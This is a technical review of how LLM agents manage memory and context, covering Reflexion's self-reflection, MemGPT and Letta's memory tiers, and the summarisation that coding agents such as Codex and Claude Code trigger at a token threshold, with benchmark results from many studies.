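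Bai and colleagues also retested ALFWorld and HotPotQA with GPT-4o mini, varying how often the actor saw its reflections. On ALFWorld, the agent solved 102 of 134 tasks when it always saw them and 100 when it never did. It solved the most, 109, when the program withheld them a quarter of the time. On HotPotQA, it answered 49 of 100 questions with reflections and 50 without. Retrying alone raised the HotPotQA score from 36 to 50, whereas Shinn and colleagues had found that retries without reflection never corrected a failed answer. The newer runs used a different model and half as many ALFWorld attempts, so they don't replicate the original experiment, but they suggest that its 22-point advantage is far from general.

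The likely reason is that a lesson narrows the search. In one WebShop case, the agent without memory tried a different product and succeeded on its second attempt, while the agent with a reflection failed all six times. On ALFWorld, always showing reflections solved 15 tasks that plain retrying missed, but missed 13 that plain retrying solved. Bai and colleagues propose showing a model how many attempts are left and having it divide them among rival strategies. This beat plain retrying in all six settings, by 1.6 to 17 points, although the gains for GLM-4.7-FlashX could be noise.

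### Correcting oneself without outside feedback

In the HotPotQA experiments, the program checks each of Reflexion's answers against the correct one and tells the agent when it is wrong. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, objected that this removes much of the difficulty. If the agent retries only after wrong answers, its score can't fall. With this help, GPT-4's score on HotPotQA rose from 49% to 59%. When GPT-4 had to decide for itself whether to change its answer, its score fell to 43% after two rounds, and its score on school maths fell from 95.5% to 89%. They concluded that the models couldn't properly judge their own reasoning.

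Newer models are little better at revising their own answers. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) showed models their first answers to multiple-choice maths questions and asked whether they wanted to keep or revise each one. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.1%, and GPT-5 mini's from 96.8% to 96.4%. Five older models did no better by revising than by answering again from scratch, while human annotators improved from 83% to 88% on average.

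Tao and colleagues then told the older models whether each first answer was right. This raised accuracy by 1.1 to 7.4 points over unaided revision, but much of the gain came from keeping right answers. Llama 3.1 corrected only 17% of the answers it was told were wrong, fewer than the 33% expected from guessing among the other three options. A reflection therefore needs more than the information that an attempt failed.

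A model can learn something by checking its own work, so their claim that revision can't reduce a model's uncertainty without outside information is too strong. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested models on finding values that make a logical formula true, a problem where solutions are hard to find but easy to check. A second pass raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 75.6% to 93.6%. Across five models, it made a right answer wrong in at most 2.1% of cases, compared with up to 13% on harder reasoning questions. The study's baseline was a single pass, so some of the gain may come simply from having a second try.

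This suggests that reflection works best when failure leaves visible evidence, such as a failing test or a button that does nothing. Failures in many real tasks leave no such evidence, and the agent may believe it has succeeded. In *Re-ReST*, Dou, Yang and colleagues (2024) kept the ALFWorld triggers but used reflection only during training, because they judged that good feedback is often missing when an agent is in use.

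### Wrong lessons

A verdict of "fail" doesn't identify the step that caused the failure, so the self-reflection model has to guess. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared such guesses with annotated records of 1,821 attempts. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B each noticed the failure, found the right steps and named the right cause in fewer than 30% of cases.

The researchers also measured how often agents avoided repeating a mistake caused by a single wrong action. Agents avoided it 48.5% of the time after a fully correct reflection and 37.3% of the time otherwise. Their figures imply a rate of only about 21% for agents that found the right steps but misread the cause. Harder cases may explain some of that gap, but it suggests that a partly correct lesson can be worse than a vague one.

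A wrong lesson can lead the agent to solve a different task. *MAR* (2025) describes a HumanEval problem that asks for the sum of the squares of the odd numbers in a list. The function is called double_the_difference, and after a failed attempt the agent wrote in its reflection that the function should double the difference of the elements. It then rewrote the code to do that.

Shinn and colleagues' paper has a milder case. An agent answering a question about an actor in the sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!* wrongly picks Gorden Kaye. The reflection advises searching for Gorden Kaye, but the second attempt succeeds because the agent searches for Sam Kelly instead.

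A wrong lesson in the buffer can carry over into later reflections, because they build on it. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) studied old ALFWorld logs from Reflexion with GPT-3.5 Turbo. In 16 of the 50 environments that needed a reflection, at least half of the later reflections were near-copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 reflections in those 16 environments named the task's object. In one environment, the task was to put a cool mug in the coffee machine, but all 14 reflections discussed a tomato and a microwave.

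A count of zero is suspicious because the agent rereads the task on every attempt. A mismatch between the numbering of the logs and the task files would also produce a zero. With GPT-4o mini, every reflection named the right object, but the agent solved only two of the 16 environments.

Dixit and colleagues also reran the 16 environments with GPT-3.5 Turbo and an empty memory. The agent solved two on the first attempt, which had taken seven and eight attempts with reflections. It failed the other 14 ten times in a row, so bad lessons can't be the whole explanation for the failures. When a parser listed the actions that had produced "Nothing happens" and gave that list to the self-reflection model, the agent solved three environments.

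### Later reflective memories

In Reflexion, a lesson lasts at most three further attempts at one task. Later systems, such as ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet and Agentic Context Engineering, were built to carry lessons from one task to the next, which raises both the benefit of a good lesson and the harm of a bad one. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that wrongly concludes that a certain call always returns an error, never makes the call again, and so never discovers its mistake.

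Counting how often a lesson recurs doesn't protect against harmful ones. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), many separate runs led to the same rule for reading long lists: keep requesting pages until one has fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page and failed a task it had passed without the memory. The researchers had to correct the rule by hand.

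Reflexion drops the oldest lesson, however useful it is. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), a model instead rewrites the whole memory after each episode and chooses what to keep within a 32-kilobyte limit. It can save an old lesson that still matters, but it can also delete one by mistake.

More elaborate note-keeping doesn't reliably fix the problem. When Bai and colleagues adapted two of these methods to repeated attempts at a single task, the results were again mixed. Their version of Agentic Context Engineering, which adds entries to a growing playbook, beat plain retrying in five of six settings, and their version of Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites a single sheet of notes, did so in two.

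### How far "passive" fits

Liu and colleagues' criticism about content doesn't apply well to Reflexion. The self-reflection model selects what is important to write down, and its input includes the outcome of the attempt, which isn't yet available to a model summarising halfway through a task.

The complaint about timing is partly right. The two ALFWorld rules are fixed heuristics, and the second can end an attempt that is going well but slowly. But reflection follows a wrong answer on HotPotQA and a failed test on programming tasks, which are sensible times to reflect. The word "passive" fits the buffer best, because its size and its rule for forgetting don't depend on what the lessons contain.

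The need to reset the environment between attempts is a more serious limit than any of these rules. An agent that has sent an email or paid a bill can't start again from a clean state. Even where a reset is possible, a lesson such as "the lamp is on desk 1" helps only if the room is the same on the next attempt.

*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) removes Reflexion's reset between attempts and has the agent reflect during a single attempt, with a buffer of three reflections. The program adds the buffer to the history after each failure signal, so the context grows instead of shrinking. On tasks that control several devices, five of six models scored 1.5 to 5.5 points lower with this method than with a single plain prompt. On 25 failure-recovery tasks, the differences were within the noise.

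Reflexion shortens the context only by resetting it between attempts, since the notes it writes add to the context. The history still grows during each attempt, so a task too long for the window in one attempt will be too long in the next. Such a task needs compression during the attempt, either by a fixed rule or by an agent prompted to compress as it works.

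## MemGPT: memory tiers with a warning and a forced flush

MemGPT shortens the context while a task is still running and keeps a searchable copy of everything it removes. Packer, Wooders and colleagues (*MemGPT*, 2023) took the idea from virtual memory, in which an operating system moves data between fast memory and disk so that programs can use more memory than the machine has. The context window corresponds to the fast memory, and external databases to the disk. They tested it on long conversations and on documents larger than the window, when GPT-4 could read only 8,192 tokens at once.

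### Two tiers and the functions between them

The prompt has three parts, in this order:

- The system instructions describe the memory and how to use it. The model can't change them.
- The working context is a block of fixed size for important facts, such as the user's name and preferences. The model can change it, but only by calling a function.
- The queue holds recent messages, function calls and their results. Its first entry is a summary of messages that have already left the window.

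MemGPT keeps two stores outside the context window. Recall storage is a database of every message, and archival storage holds text of any length, such as uploaded documents or the model's own notes. The program copies each message to recall storage when handling it, long before the message leaves the queue.

The model moves text between the tiers by calling functions. If a user mentions a new job, the model can call a function to replace the old employer in its working context. If the user later asks about a trip they discussed months ago, the model can search recall storage, and the program adds the results to the end of the queue, one page at a time so that they don't overflow the window. The model can also set a flag in the call to run again immediately instead of waiting for the user, which lets it read the results and search again. When a call fails, for example because the working context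 is full, the program returns the error to the model.

### One conversation in an 8,192-token window

A component called the queue manager keeps the prompt within the window. Packer and colleagues give example settings in which a warning comes when the prompt fills 70% of the window, and a flush at 100% evicts messages worth 50% of the window. Suppose, as in the MemGPT paper's rough estimates, that the fixed parts of the prompt take 1,000 tokens and each message takes 50. Suppose also that each summary takes 200. The warning then comes at 5,734 tokens, and the conversation runs as follows.

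| Message | Event | Prompt before | Prompt after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | First warning | 5,750 | 5,750 |
| 144 | First flush, removing messages 1 to 82 | 8,200 | 4,300 |
| 173 | Second warning | 5,750 | 5,750 |
| 222 | Second flush, removing messages 83 to 164 | 8,200 | 4,100 |

The warning is a system message in the queue that gives the model a chance to copy important facts to the working context or archival storage. Here the model has 49 messages to do this before the flush. The flush removes the oldest messages, whether or not the model has saved anything from them. The flush depth is about 0.54, shallower than the median of 0.73 in the Copilot trace.

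At each flush, the queue manager generates a new summary from the old summary and the messages it is removing, which makes the summary recursive. In the example, the eleventh flush comes at message 960, and by then the content of the first 82 messages has been rewritten 11 times. If each rewrite had a 90% chance of keeping a given detail, the detail would have a 31% chance of surviving all 11. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* calls this loss summarization drift and notes that it affects details that appear rarely in the history, however important they are.

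Most of the appeal of MemGPT's design is that evicted messages can be recovered. The originals stay in recall storage, so the summary doesn't have to hold every detail, only enough to indicate that there is something to search for. Wu and Gartner (2026), in *Context Cartography*, distinguish compaction that archives the original first from compaction that destroys it, and attribute the gradual loss of knowledge under repeated rewriting to the destructive kind.

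The layout works poorly with prompt caching, though. The working context and the summary both come before the messages, so a flush or a single edit to the working context forces the provider to recompute the whole message queue. That hardly matters in an 8,192-token context, but with 150,000 tokens of messages, each edit would cost about $1.17 extra at Claude Fable 5.2 prices.

### Is MemGPT passive?

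Liu and colleagues call MemGPT passively triggered, and the flush fits that description. It happens when the token count reaches a threshold, whatever the agent is doing, and it removes a fixed share of the window, oldest messages first, regardless of their content. The model can copy text out of the queue beforehand, but it can't postpone the flush or choose which messages are removed.

Apart from the warning and forced flush, MemGPT can be called active because the model manages its own memory. Packer and colleagues describe its memory edits and retrieval as "entirely self-directed". The model can save a fact at message 10, long before any warning, correct it at message 50, and search its stores at any point. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* sorts memory systems by who decides what to store, retrieve and discard. It classes MemGPT as "prompted self-control", separate from systems that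 follow fixed rules such as summarising every few turns.

Both descriptions are accurate, but they apply to different parts of MemGPT. Removal from context is passive, while the model decides what to save and retrieve. An agent fixing a bug could still lose the text of a function in the middle of an edit, so the complaint about timing stands. But the agent may need only one search to get the text back, whereas plain deletion would lose it. Whether the model actually makes that search is an empirical question.

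### The 2023 experiments

In the deep memory retrieval test, an agent answers a question about earlier conversations. Packer and colleagues used chats in which two people, each playing a persona, talked over five sessions of about a dozen messages each. One language model wrote a question for each chat, and another judged the answers. The table shows the percentage correct.

| Model | Given a summary of the chats | With MemGPT |
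|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.7 | 66.9 |
| GPT-4 | 32.1 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 35.3 | 93.4 |

The 60-point gap for GPT-4 comes from a comparison in which the two sides had different information. The baseline models saw only a lossy summary of the five sessions, meant to imitate recursive summarisation, while MemGPT could search the complete record. The questions widened the gap, because the question writer was told to ask only about things in the old chat log and never about anything in the short persona descriptions. A typical answer would be the shell necklace that someone bought in Hawaii, which is the sort of detail that a summary leaves out.

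The instructions also differed. The baselines had to reply "NO ANSWER" if they lacked the information, while MemGPT had to give its best guess. This difference favours MemGPT, but it probably accounts for little of the gap.

A fairer baseline is to put the whole conversation in the context window. Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Zep*, using the same test and GPT-4 Turbo, and scored 94.4%, one point above MemGPT. With GPT-4o mini, the full conversation scored 98.0%. Their own summaries, one per session, scored 78.6% with GPT-4 Turbo, against 35.3% for the baseline in the MemGPT paper, so a good part of the original gap came from the quality of the summary. They sell a competing memory product and couldn't reproduce MemGPT's result with GPT-4o mini, but I see little reason to doubt the full-conversation baseline because it is so simple.

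Each conversation in this test has at most 60 messages, or 3,000 tokens at 50 tokens per message. GPT-4 could have read that in full even in 2023. With 1,000 tokens of instructions added, the total still wouldn't have reached MemGPT's warning point. The test therefore shows that GPT-4 could search a message database well, but it doesn't show how the model performs under memory pressure.

Packer and colleagues also tested MemGPT on documents, using 50 questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. The baselines received as many of the top results from a single similarity search as would fit in the context window, while MemGPT could page through the results or search again. MemGPT's accuracy stayed level however many documents the test allowed. The baselines were limited by what the search had found, and they lost accuracy when documents were truncated to fit more in. The right document was often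 outside the first dozen results, so more paging should have helped, but MemGPT often stopped before reaching the end of the results.

The third test used 140 pairs of random identifiers, about 8,000 tokens in all. The model receives a key and has to return its value, but the value may itself be a key, so a question can need up to four lookups in a row. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell to zero at the first level of nesting, and the accuracy of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo fell to zero by the third. The number of lookups didn't affect MemGPT with GPT-4. MemGPT did worse with GPT-4 Turbo than with GPT-4, even though Turbo is newer and has a window 16 times as large, because the model stopped looking things up too early.

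This is better evidence for MemGPT than the conversation test, because the baselines had all the information in their prompts and still failed. But it supports searching in several steps more than it supports the tiers, since an agent with an ordinary lookup tool and no memory management might have done just as well.

### What Letta changed

MemGPT's developers turned it into Letta, a framework for running agents in production. *Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Letta still separates a compact core memory (MemGPT's working context) from archival memory and gives the model functions to read and write both. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) lists a permanent database, better tool integration and memory stored as files among Letta's additions.

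Letta also reorganises its memory in the background, in what its developers call sleep time. Wu and Gartner treat this as a maintenance cycle that works on stored text without moving it through the window. In principle, the model then doesn't have to tidy its notes mid-conversation when a warning arrives. But Letta still follows a fixed rule, automatically writing a recursive summary when the window overflows.

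### Benchmarks of long-term memory

Later benchmarks use much longer histories than the 60 messages of the 2023 test. LoCoMo tests question answering over conversations of up to 35 sessions. LongMemEval-S has 500 questions, each with a chat history of about 115,000 tokens. MemoryArena instead gives the agent chains of tasks, such as a series of purchases, in which later steps depend on what it learned in earlier ones.

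In *Leto*, Chen and Paracha (2026) ran Letta on all three benchmarks alongside their own system, also called Leto, and several baselines. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S, and the average progress through a chain for MemoryArena. The full-history runs used GPT-4o mini for the question sets and GPT-5 mini for MemoryArena.

| Method | LoCoMo | LongMemEval-S | MemoryArena |
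|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 4.6 | 6.4 | 23.4 |
| Full history in the window | 74.4 | 51.6 | 30.3 |
| Search over the raw history | 74.6 | 66.4 | 29.6 |
| Letta | 51.4 | 36.6 | 31.2 |
| Leto | 71.8 | 73.2 | 32.0 |

On the question sets, Letta did much better than no memory but worse than the full history or a plain search, probably because it retrieved very little. It retrieved an average of 55 tokens per question on LoCoMo and 86 on LongMemEval-S, compared with about 2,000 and 9,800 for the plain search. Only 26% of the important words in the relevant messages reached the model on LoCoMo, and 30% on LongMemEval-S.

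Letta did far better in its own evaluation, which *Fidelity Before Structure* cites. It scored 74.0% on LoCoMo with GPT-4o mini, 23 points above Chen and Paracha's figure, by storing the conversations as files and searching them by meaning. This setup is closer to plain search than the one Chen and Paracha tested. The two evaluations may also have graded answers differently, but a gap this large suggests that the result depends heavily on Letta's configuration.

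On MemoryArena, Letta completed 18.0% of chains, against 14.8% with the full history and 10.6% with no memory, and was the best of the six outside systems that Chen and Paracha tested. Its lead over the full history is fragile. In physics, one of its best environments, Letta completed 55% of chains and the full history 50%, a difference of one chain out of 20. Chen and Paracha found no effect close to the one that *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* reports from the benchmark's original paper, where completion fell from over 80% to about 45% when a full history replaced an active memory.

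Omri and colleagues found the weakest results for Letta. They fed five histories of about 360,000 tokens each to nine external memory systems, all running on the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, and asked 300 questions. Letta answered 27.7% correctly, compared with 47.0% for BM25, a decades-old formula for ranking text by shared keywords. Letta took 14.4 hours and 18,394 model calls, compared with 16 minutes and 300 calls for BM25, and used about 26 times as much energy. Letta's token use rose steeply once a history passed 256,000 tokens, because for every new piece of text the model searches and assesses a growing store before it writes.

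Some of this comes from the model. The researchers had to cap Letta's function calls because local models otherwise issued hundreds of duplicates, and they had switched off the model's extended reasoning. Packer and colleagues had already seen GPT-3.5's poor function calling hurt MemGPT in a similar way. The tests also load a finished history into memory, whereas MemGPT is designed for an agent that takes notes as it talks. When Rasmussen and colleagues tried MemGPT on LongMemEval, it couldn't import existing conversations, so they put the messages in archival storage, but they never got it to answer successfully.

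A separate memory can still work better than putting the full history in the model's context. On LongMemEval-S, Rasmussen and colleagues' own system scored 71.2% with GPT-4o, 11 points higher than the same model given the full history, and cut the median response time from 29 seconds to under 3. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, its lead was 8 points. Both models are old, and newer ones may make better use of a long history, but agents would still need a separate memory for histories too long for any context window.

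### How tiers fail

An agent with memory tiers can fail even when every message is stored. The most basic problem is that the model doesn't search for information when nothing in its context points to it, which *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* calls memory blindness. For example, Chen and Paracha describe a user who mentions using a wheelchair in one conversation, then asks for a hotel in a later one without repeating it. Nothing in the request suggests searching for that fact, and a search for hotels won't find it.

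The working context is meant to prevent this, since the model sees it on every call, but it works only if the model put the right fact there. In the PrefEval benchmark, a user states a preference and, ten unrelated turns later, makes a request that the preference should affect. Letta's agent respected the preference 18.6% of the time, and in 47.0% of cases it violated the preference without any sign of knowing about it. Leto, which rewrites a short user profile between conversations and puts it in every prompt, respected the preference 60.5% of the time.

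Even with the full history in the window, GPT-4o mini followed the preference only 3.3% of the time. A short profile evidently works better than a long transcript, at least for a small model. This supports the idea behind MemGPT's working context, even though Letta used it poorly here.

A model can also save too late. In the 8,192-token example, the warning comes 49 messages before the flush only because the messages are short. An agent at 5,700 tokens that receives a 3,000-token test log passes both the warning and the flush point in one step and has no chance to save anything. A larger window makes this less likely. With 200,000 tokens, the 30% between the warning and the flush has room for 30 calls that add 2,000 tokens each.

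Writing to memory also takes time. Omri and colleagues simulated tasks in which a new session starts every five seconds and depends on earlier ones. When the program didn't wait for writes to finish, Letta and four other systems answered from memory that was at least one session out of date. A five-second gap is a harsh test for a chat assistant whose user comes back the next day, but not for an agent working through a task.

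The search may return the wrong thing, or the right thing with a crucial part missing. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that separates these cases. It doesn't cover Letta, but the four systems it covers have the same basic operations. In one test, the system stores the fact that a character draws elaborate maps only after a negotiation, and is then asked whether he would draw one after meditating. A system that has shortened the fact to "draws elaborate maps" will get this wrong. In another, a user mentions liking several hats, each in a separate conversation, and the system is asked which to pack. It may treat a new favourite as a correction and overwrite the old one.

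Retrieving more memories or using a stronger model helped little and sometimes made things worse. Garg and colleagues attribute the limits to the systems' design. MemGPT has an advantage on one of their tests, which spreads a chain of facts over separate memories, so a single search on the question may find only the first link. Their program retrieves memories once per question, while MemGPT can search repeatedly, as it did with the nested keys. MemGPT also keeps the original messages, so the model can recover an overwritten note or a dropped condition if it checks them.

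Bad retrieval can leave an agent worse off than having no memory. PERMA is a benchmark of personalised tasks. In its harder version, where a task draws on preferences from several areas of a user's life, Letta completed 54.8% of tasks and the agent with no memory completed 60.5%. With only 157 tasks, the difference could be noise. But Letta also scored highest of any system on PERMA's measure of how well the retrieved text matched the user's true preferences, so it apparently failed tasks even with the right preferences in the prompt.

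None of these failures produces an error message. An agent that evicts or retrieves the wrong text just gives a slightly worse answer, and *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* warns that such mistakes build up unnoticed unless someone logs and reviews each memory operation. Standard tests may also miss them. According to *ATANT v1.1* (2026), the evaluations of MemGPT and Letta score whether the agent completes the task and calls the right memory functions, not whether the stored contents are correct, so an agent could pass with outdated or contradictory facts in its memory.

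## Automatic summarisation at a token threshold

Most deployed agents use a simpler version of MemGPT's flush. This is the compaction in the 100-call example, and it fits the description "passively triggered" better than the other methods here.

### One compaction, step by step

The program counts the tokens in the prompt as the agent works. Once the count passes the threshold, the program makes an extra call to a model, sending it the history and a fixed prompt asking for a summary. A typical prompt, used in the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework Inspect, asks for an overview of the task, the current state, important discoveries, next steps and any other context worth preserving, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. Inspect then restarts the agent from the system messages, the original input and the summary.

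Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also restores some exact text. According to Anthropic, right after a compaction it re-reads up to five files that the agent has read or edited, choosing the most recently modified. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, only its path is restored. This partly addresses the complaint that a threshold can trigger compaction in the middle of an edit, because the agent may immediately get back the text it was editing. But a file that the agent has read but not yet edited can be left out if five others were modified more recently.

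Anything that exists only in the conversation is not protected from summarisation. Claude Code loads some project rules only when the agent touches matching files, and compaction summarises them along with the rest of the conversation. The same can happen to a constraint that the user mentioned in passing.

### Default thresholds

For Codex, OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists a token limit that triggers compaction, with a default that depends on the model. Daniel Vaughan's *Mastering Context Compaction in Codex CLI* (2026) gives the rule for combining it with the size of the window:

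effective limit = min(user's limit, 0.9 × context window)

With a 256,000-token window, a user who asks for a limit of 250,000 tokens gets 230,400. OpenAI added this cap because compaction kept failing from overflows. The summarising call has to fit the whole history and leave room for the summary.

The table compares five programs. Docker and Coder document the defaults of their own agents, Docker Agent and Mux. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's trigger point depends on the model and the configuration, and lists the defaults for each model in its documentation. The table's figure for Claude Code applies to models with a million-token window and comes from Unblocked's *Claude Code Context Window* (2026).

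| Program | Default trigger | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Depends on the model, at most 90% of the window | Token limit, summary prompt |
| Claude Code | Depends on the model, about 967,000 tokens in a window of a million | Token limit, focus of the summary, which part to summarise |
| Inspect | 90% of the window | Threshold, method, summary prompt, summarising model |
| Docker Agent | 90% of the window | Threshold, or switch it off |
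| Mux | 70% of the window | Threshold up to 90%, or switch it off |

With these defaults, compaction mostly serves to avoid overflow. In the 100-call example, where the history grows by 2,000 tokens per call, a threshold of 967,000 tokens would first trigger compaction at call 480.

Users can control more than the threshold. OpenAI's sample configuration includes a setting that replaces Codex's summary prompt. In Claude Code, a user can run the compact command at any time with an instruction such as "focus on the auth bug fix", or summarise only the part of the conversation before or after a chosen message. Doing this between two subtasks gives the timing that critics of fixed rules want, but the user has to be monitoring the agent. Inspect has a feature closer to MemGPT's warning. If the agent has a tool for saving notes to files, Inspect prompts it to save important information before compaction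 starts.

### How often agents compact

*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence, covering about 13 million sessions of GitHub Copilot's coding agent from the first week of June 2026. Only 7.8% of the sessions contained a compaction, but those sessions accounted for 44.2% of all tokens. That figure includes everything the sessions read before they compacted, so it reflects how many tokens long sessions use rather than how much text depended on a summary. Most of these sessions compacted once, but one compacted 40 times.

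Copilot doesn't use a single threshold. The median compaction came when the context was 66% full, with peaks near 50%, 65%, 80% and 100%, and several of these peaks appeared even for a single model. The median cut was 72.8%, and the middle half of compactions removed between 58% and 81%. These percentages are of the whole prompt, including instructions that compaction never touches. The compaction in the 100-call example, from 110,000 tokens to 30,000, removes 72.7%, which is about typical.

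Compaction also makes users wait: the call took a median of 22% of the turn's duration. On the next call, the share of the prompt served from the cache fell by a median of 66%, and in a fifth of cases the program lost almost the entire cached prompt. The cache also expires when a user is away. After more than ten minutes of idleness, the median hit rate was already close to zero, so compacting then loses almost none of the caching discount. Claude Code and Mux can both compact idle conversations, though Mux leaves this off by default.

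The Copilot records contain token counts and timings but no text, so they can't show whether a compaction came at a bad moment for the task. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) comes a little closer to showing this, using 4,265 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 developers. It identifies compactions by sharp, lasting drops of at least 64,000 tokens. By that measure, 9.7% of sessions compacted. The rate was 18.4% for Codex and 4.5% for Claude Code, which fits Codex's shorter context window.

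In their data, 86.5% of compactions happened while the agent was working on its own, at a step that began with a tool result instead of a user's message. About 90% of all steps begin that way, so this figure alone doesn't show bad timing. For Codex, both shares are 91.9%, so its compactions fall between requests no more often than chance would predict. In Claude Code, 37% of compactions came at a user's message, compared with 12% of all steps. Users probably triggered some of those by hand before starting a new task. The end of a request is one good moment to compact, and a program could easily detect it.

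### The first few actions after a compaction

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, published in August 2026, measures the damage from each compaction immediately after it happens. The researchers ran the open-weight model MiniMax-M3 as both agent and summariser on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, with a compaction routine adapted from the open-source agent OpenClaw. At each of 590 compactions, they restored the apps to the same state and let the agent continue for up to five actions, starting from either the context before the compaction or the new summary plus the latest turn. They did 4,640 runs in total.

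Summarising the context made the agent's next action more likely to fail. About 11 more of every 100 first actions ended in an error or a refusal from the app than with the uncompacted context. The agent also repeated calls it had already made. This effect was small on the first action, about 3 in 100, but grew on the second and persisted. In a coding agent, for example, this would mean searching again for a file it had already found.

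Lost facts can't explain all of this, because an AppWorld agent can query the apps again for nearly anything it has forgotten. The researchers argue that the agent loses its place in the task. In a separate test, they took the last decision before the agent finished and sampled its next action ten times under different contexts. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, an agent working from a summary ended the task in 44.6% of samples, compared with 66.6% for the full history. When the program deleted the oldest messages instead, the figure was 77.2%. Apparently an agent can tell that the work is done more easily from the latest exchanges, word for word, than from a description of progress and plans. A prompt that asks for next steps, like Inspect's, might even encourage an agent to find more to do.

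Compaction also made results less repeatable. The table shows the percentage of 168 test tasks that the agent solved over two runs, with compaction at 4,096 tokens.

| Context | Average of two runs | Solved both times | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 85.7 | 77.4 | 94.0 |
| OpenClaw's summary prompt | 71.4 | 59.5 | 83.3 |
| Optimised summary prompt | 77.1 | 67.3 | 86.9 |

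The two runs gave different results on about 17% of tasks without compression and on 24% with OpenClaw's prompt. The agent therefore became unreliable on some tasks that it had consistently solved without compression.

The last row comes from TRACE, the researchers' remedy. They took 12 compactions that had led to errors, generated three summaries for each, and scored every summary by how many extra failed or repeated actions followed it. A model then saw the best and worst summary from each set and rewrote the summary prompt. The trigger didn't change. The new prompt recovered 5.7 of the 14.3 points lost to compaction. A second model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, scored 84.5% with the new prompt, 46.1% with OpenClaw's prompt and 82.7% without compression.

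The timing was equally arbitrary under both prompts, yet the better prompt removed a good part of the loss for one model and all of it for the other. At least in this setting, the wording of the summary request mattered a great deal, and passive compression at a fixed threshold doesn't necessarily make the agent perform worse. However, a program that compacts at 4,096 tokens does so far more often than Codex or Claude Code, so the size of these losses is weak evidence about deployed agents.

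### Ten summaries of one history

Some of the variation between runs comes from the summariser. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models summarise the same history ten times with the same prompt. The standard deviation of the summary's length was 20% to 34% of the mean for histories of 4,000 tokens and 43% to 172% for histories of 96,000 tokens. Similarity of meaning, scored so that 1 means identical, ranged across the models from 0.65 to 0.83 for the short histories and from 0.47 to 0.62 for the long ones. Agents that resume from different summaries of the same history may therefore act differently.

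The summaries also grew much less than the input, from an average of 981 tokens to 3,015 as the input increased 48-fold, from 2,000 tokens to about 96,000. Asking for a very detailed summary instead of a concise one made little difference. Cim and colleagues suspect that the models learned a standard length from the document summaries in their training data.

They solve this by splitting the history into blocks, summarising the blocks in parallel and joining the results, so that the number of blocks sets the total length. The four models, from the Llama 3 and gpt-oss families, are weak by current standards, and stronger ones may follow instructions about length better. But the finding is a reason to distrust any comparison of compaction methods based on one run per task.

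### Checking the summary before using it

A summariser has to predict what the agent will need, and once the summary has replaced the history, the agent has nothing to compare it with. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by delaying the replacement. When the context reaches the threshold, a model starts writing the summary while the agent continues with the original history. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has taken more steps, on average two in web search and nearly four in coding. Those steps show what the agent needed, and the summary did not influence them.

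A judge, by default the same model, then checks that the summary contains the facts the agent relied on in those steps and supports the same plan. If the judge scores it at least 7 out of 10, the program switches to the summary and appends the new steps. Otherwise, the program uses the judge's diagnosis to repair the summary.

About 90% of the failures that Chen and colleagues found were omissions. In one, an agent answering a search question had three candidate answers and had partly verified the right one, Tom. The summary listed only the other two, and the agent never returned to Tom. Inventions and distortions were rarer but could do as much harm. One agent had to remove a function's calls from one file and leave them in another, but the summary recorded the task as removing them everywhere, and the tests failed.

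Chen and colleagues compared Slipstream with ordinary compaction at the same thresholds on two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Seed-OSS-36B. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues with hidden tests, Slipstream's solve rate was 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points higher. On BrowseComp the gain was 1.3 to 4.6 points. Runs finished 11% to 40% sooner because the agent no longer waited for the summary. Running the summariser in parallel without the judge's check gave most of the speedup but no gain in accuracy, so the accuracy gain came from the judge.

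The judge rejected only 5.4% to 8.5% of summaries in coding, but the thresholds were so low, at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens or roughly a fifth of an average full run, that a task could be compacted several times. If a task goes through five compactions and each has a 7% chance of rejection, about 30% of tasks will have at least one summary repaired, which could help explain the gain of almost nine points.

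The low thresholds also limit how far the result extends. They are similar to the 5,000 to 20,000 tokens that Anthropic, as cited in the paper, recommends for some workloads, but unlike the defaults of coding agents. The comparison doesn't include an agent with no compression, and Qwen3.5-9B solved only 20% to 23% of the coding tasks with ordinary compaction, so Slipstream may be fixing errors that a higher threshold would have avoided. The judge can also catch only errors that appear within a few steps. In coding, 88% of the errors that compaction caused first appeared within three steps, but a compaction of 200,000 tokens could easily drop something that the agent doesn't need until much later.

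Slipstream still triggers summarisation at a fixed token count. Like TRACE, it raises accuracy by improving the summary's content, which suggests that systems with a passive trigger can improve a lot before they need a different one.

### The case for a threshold

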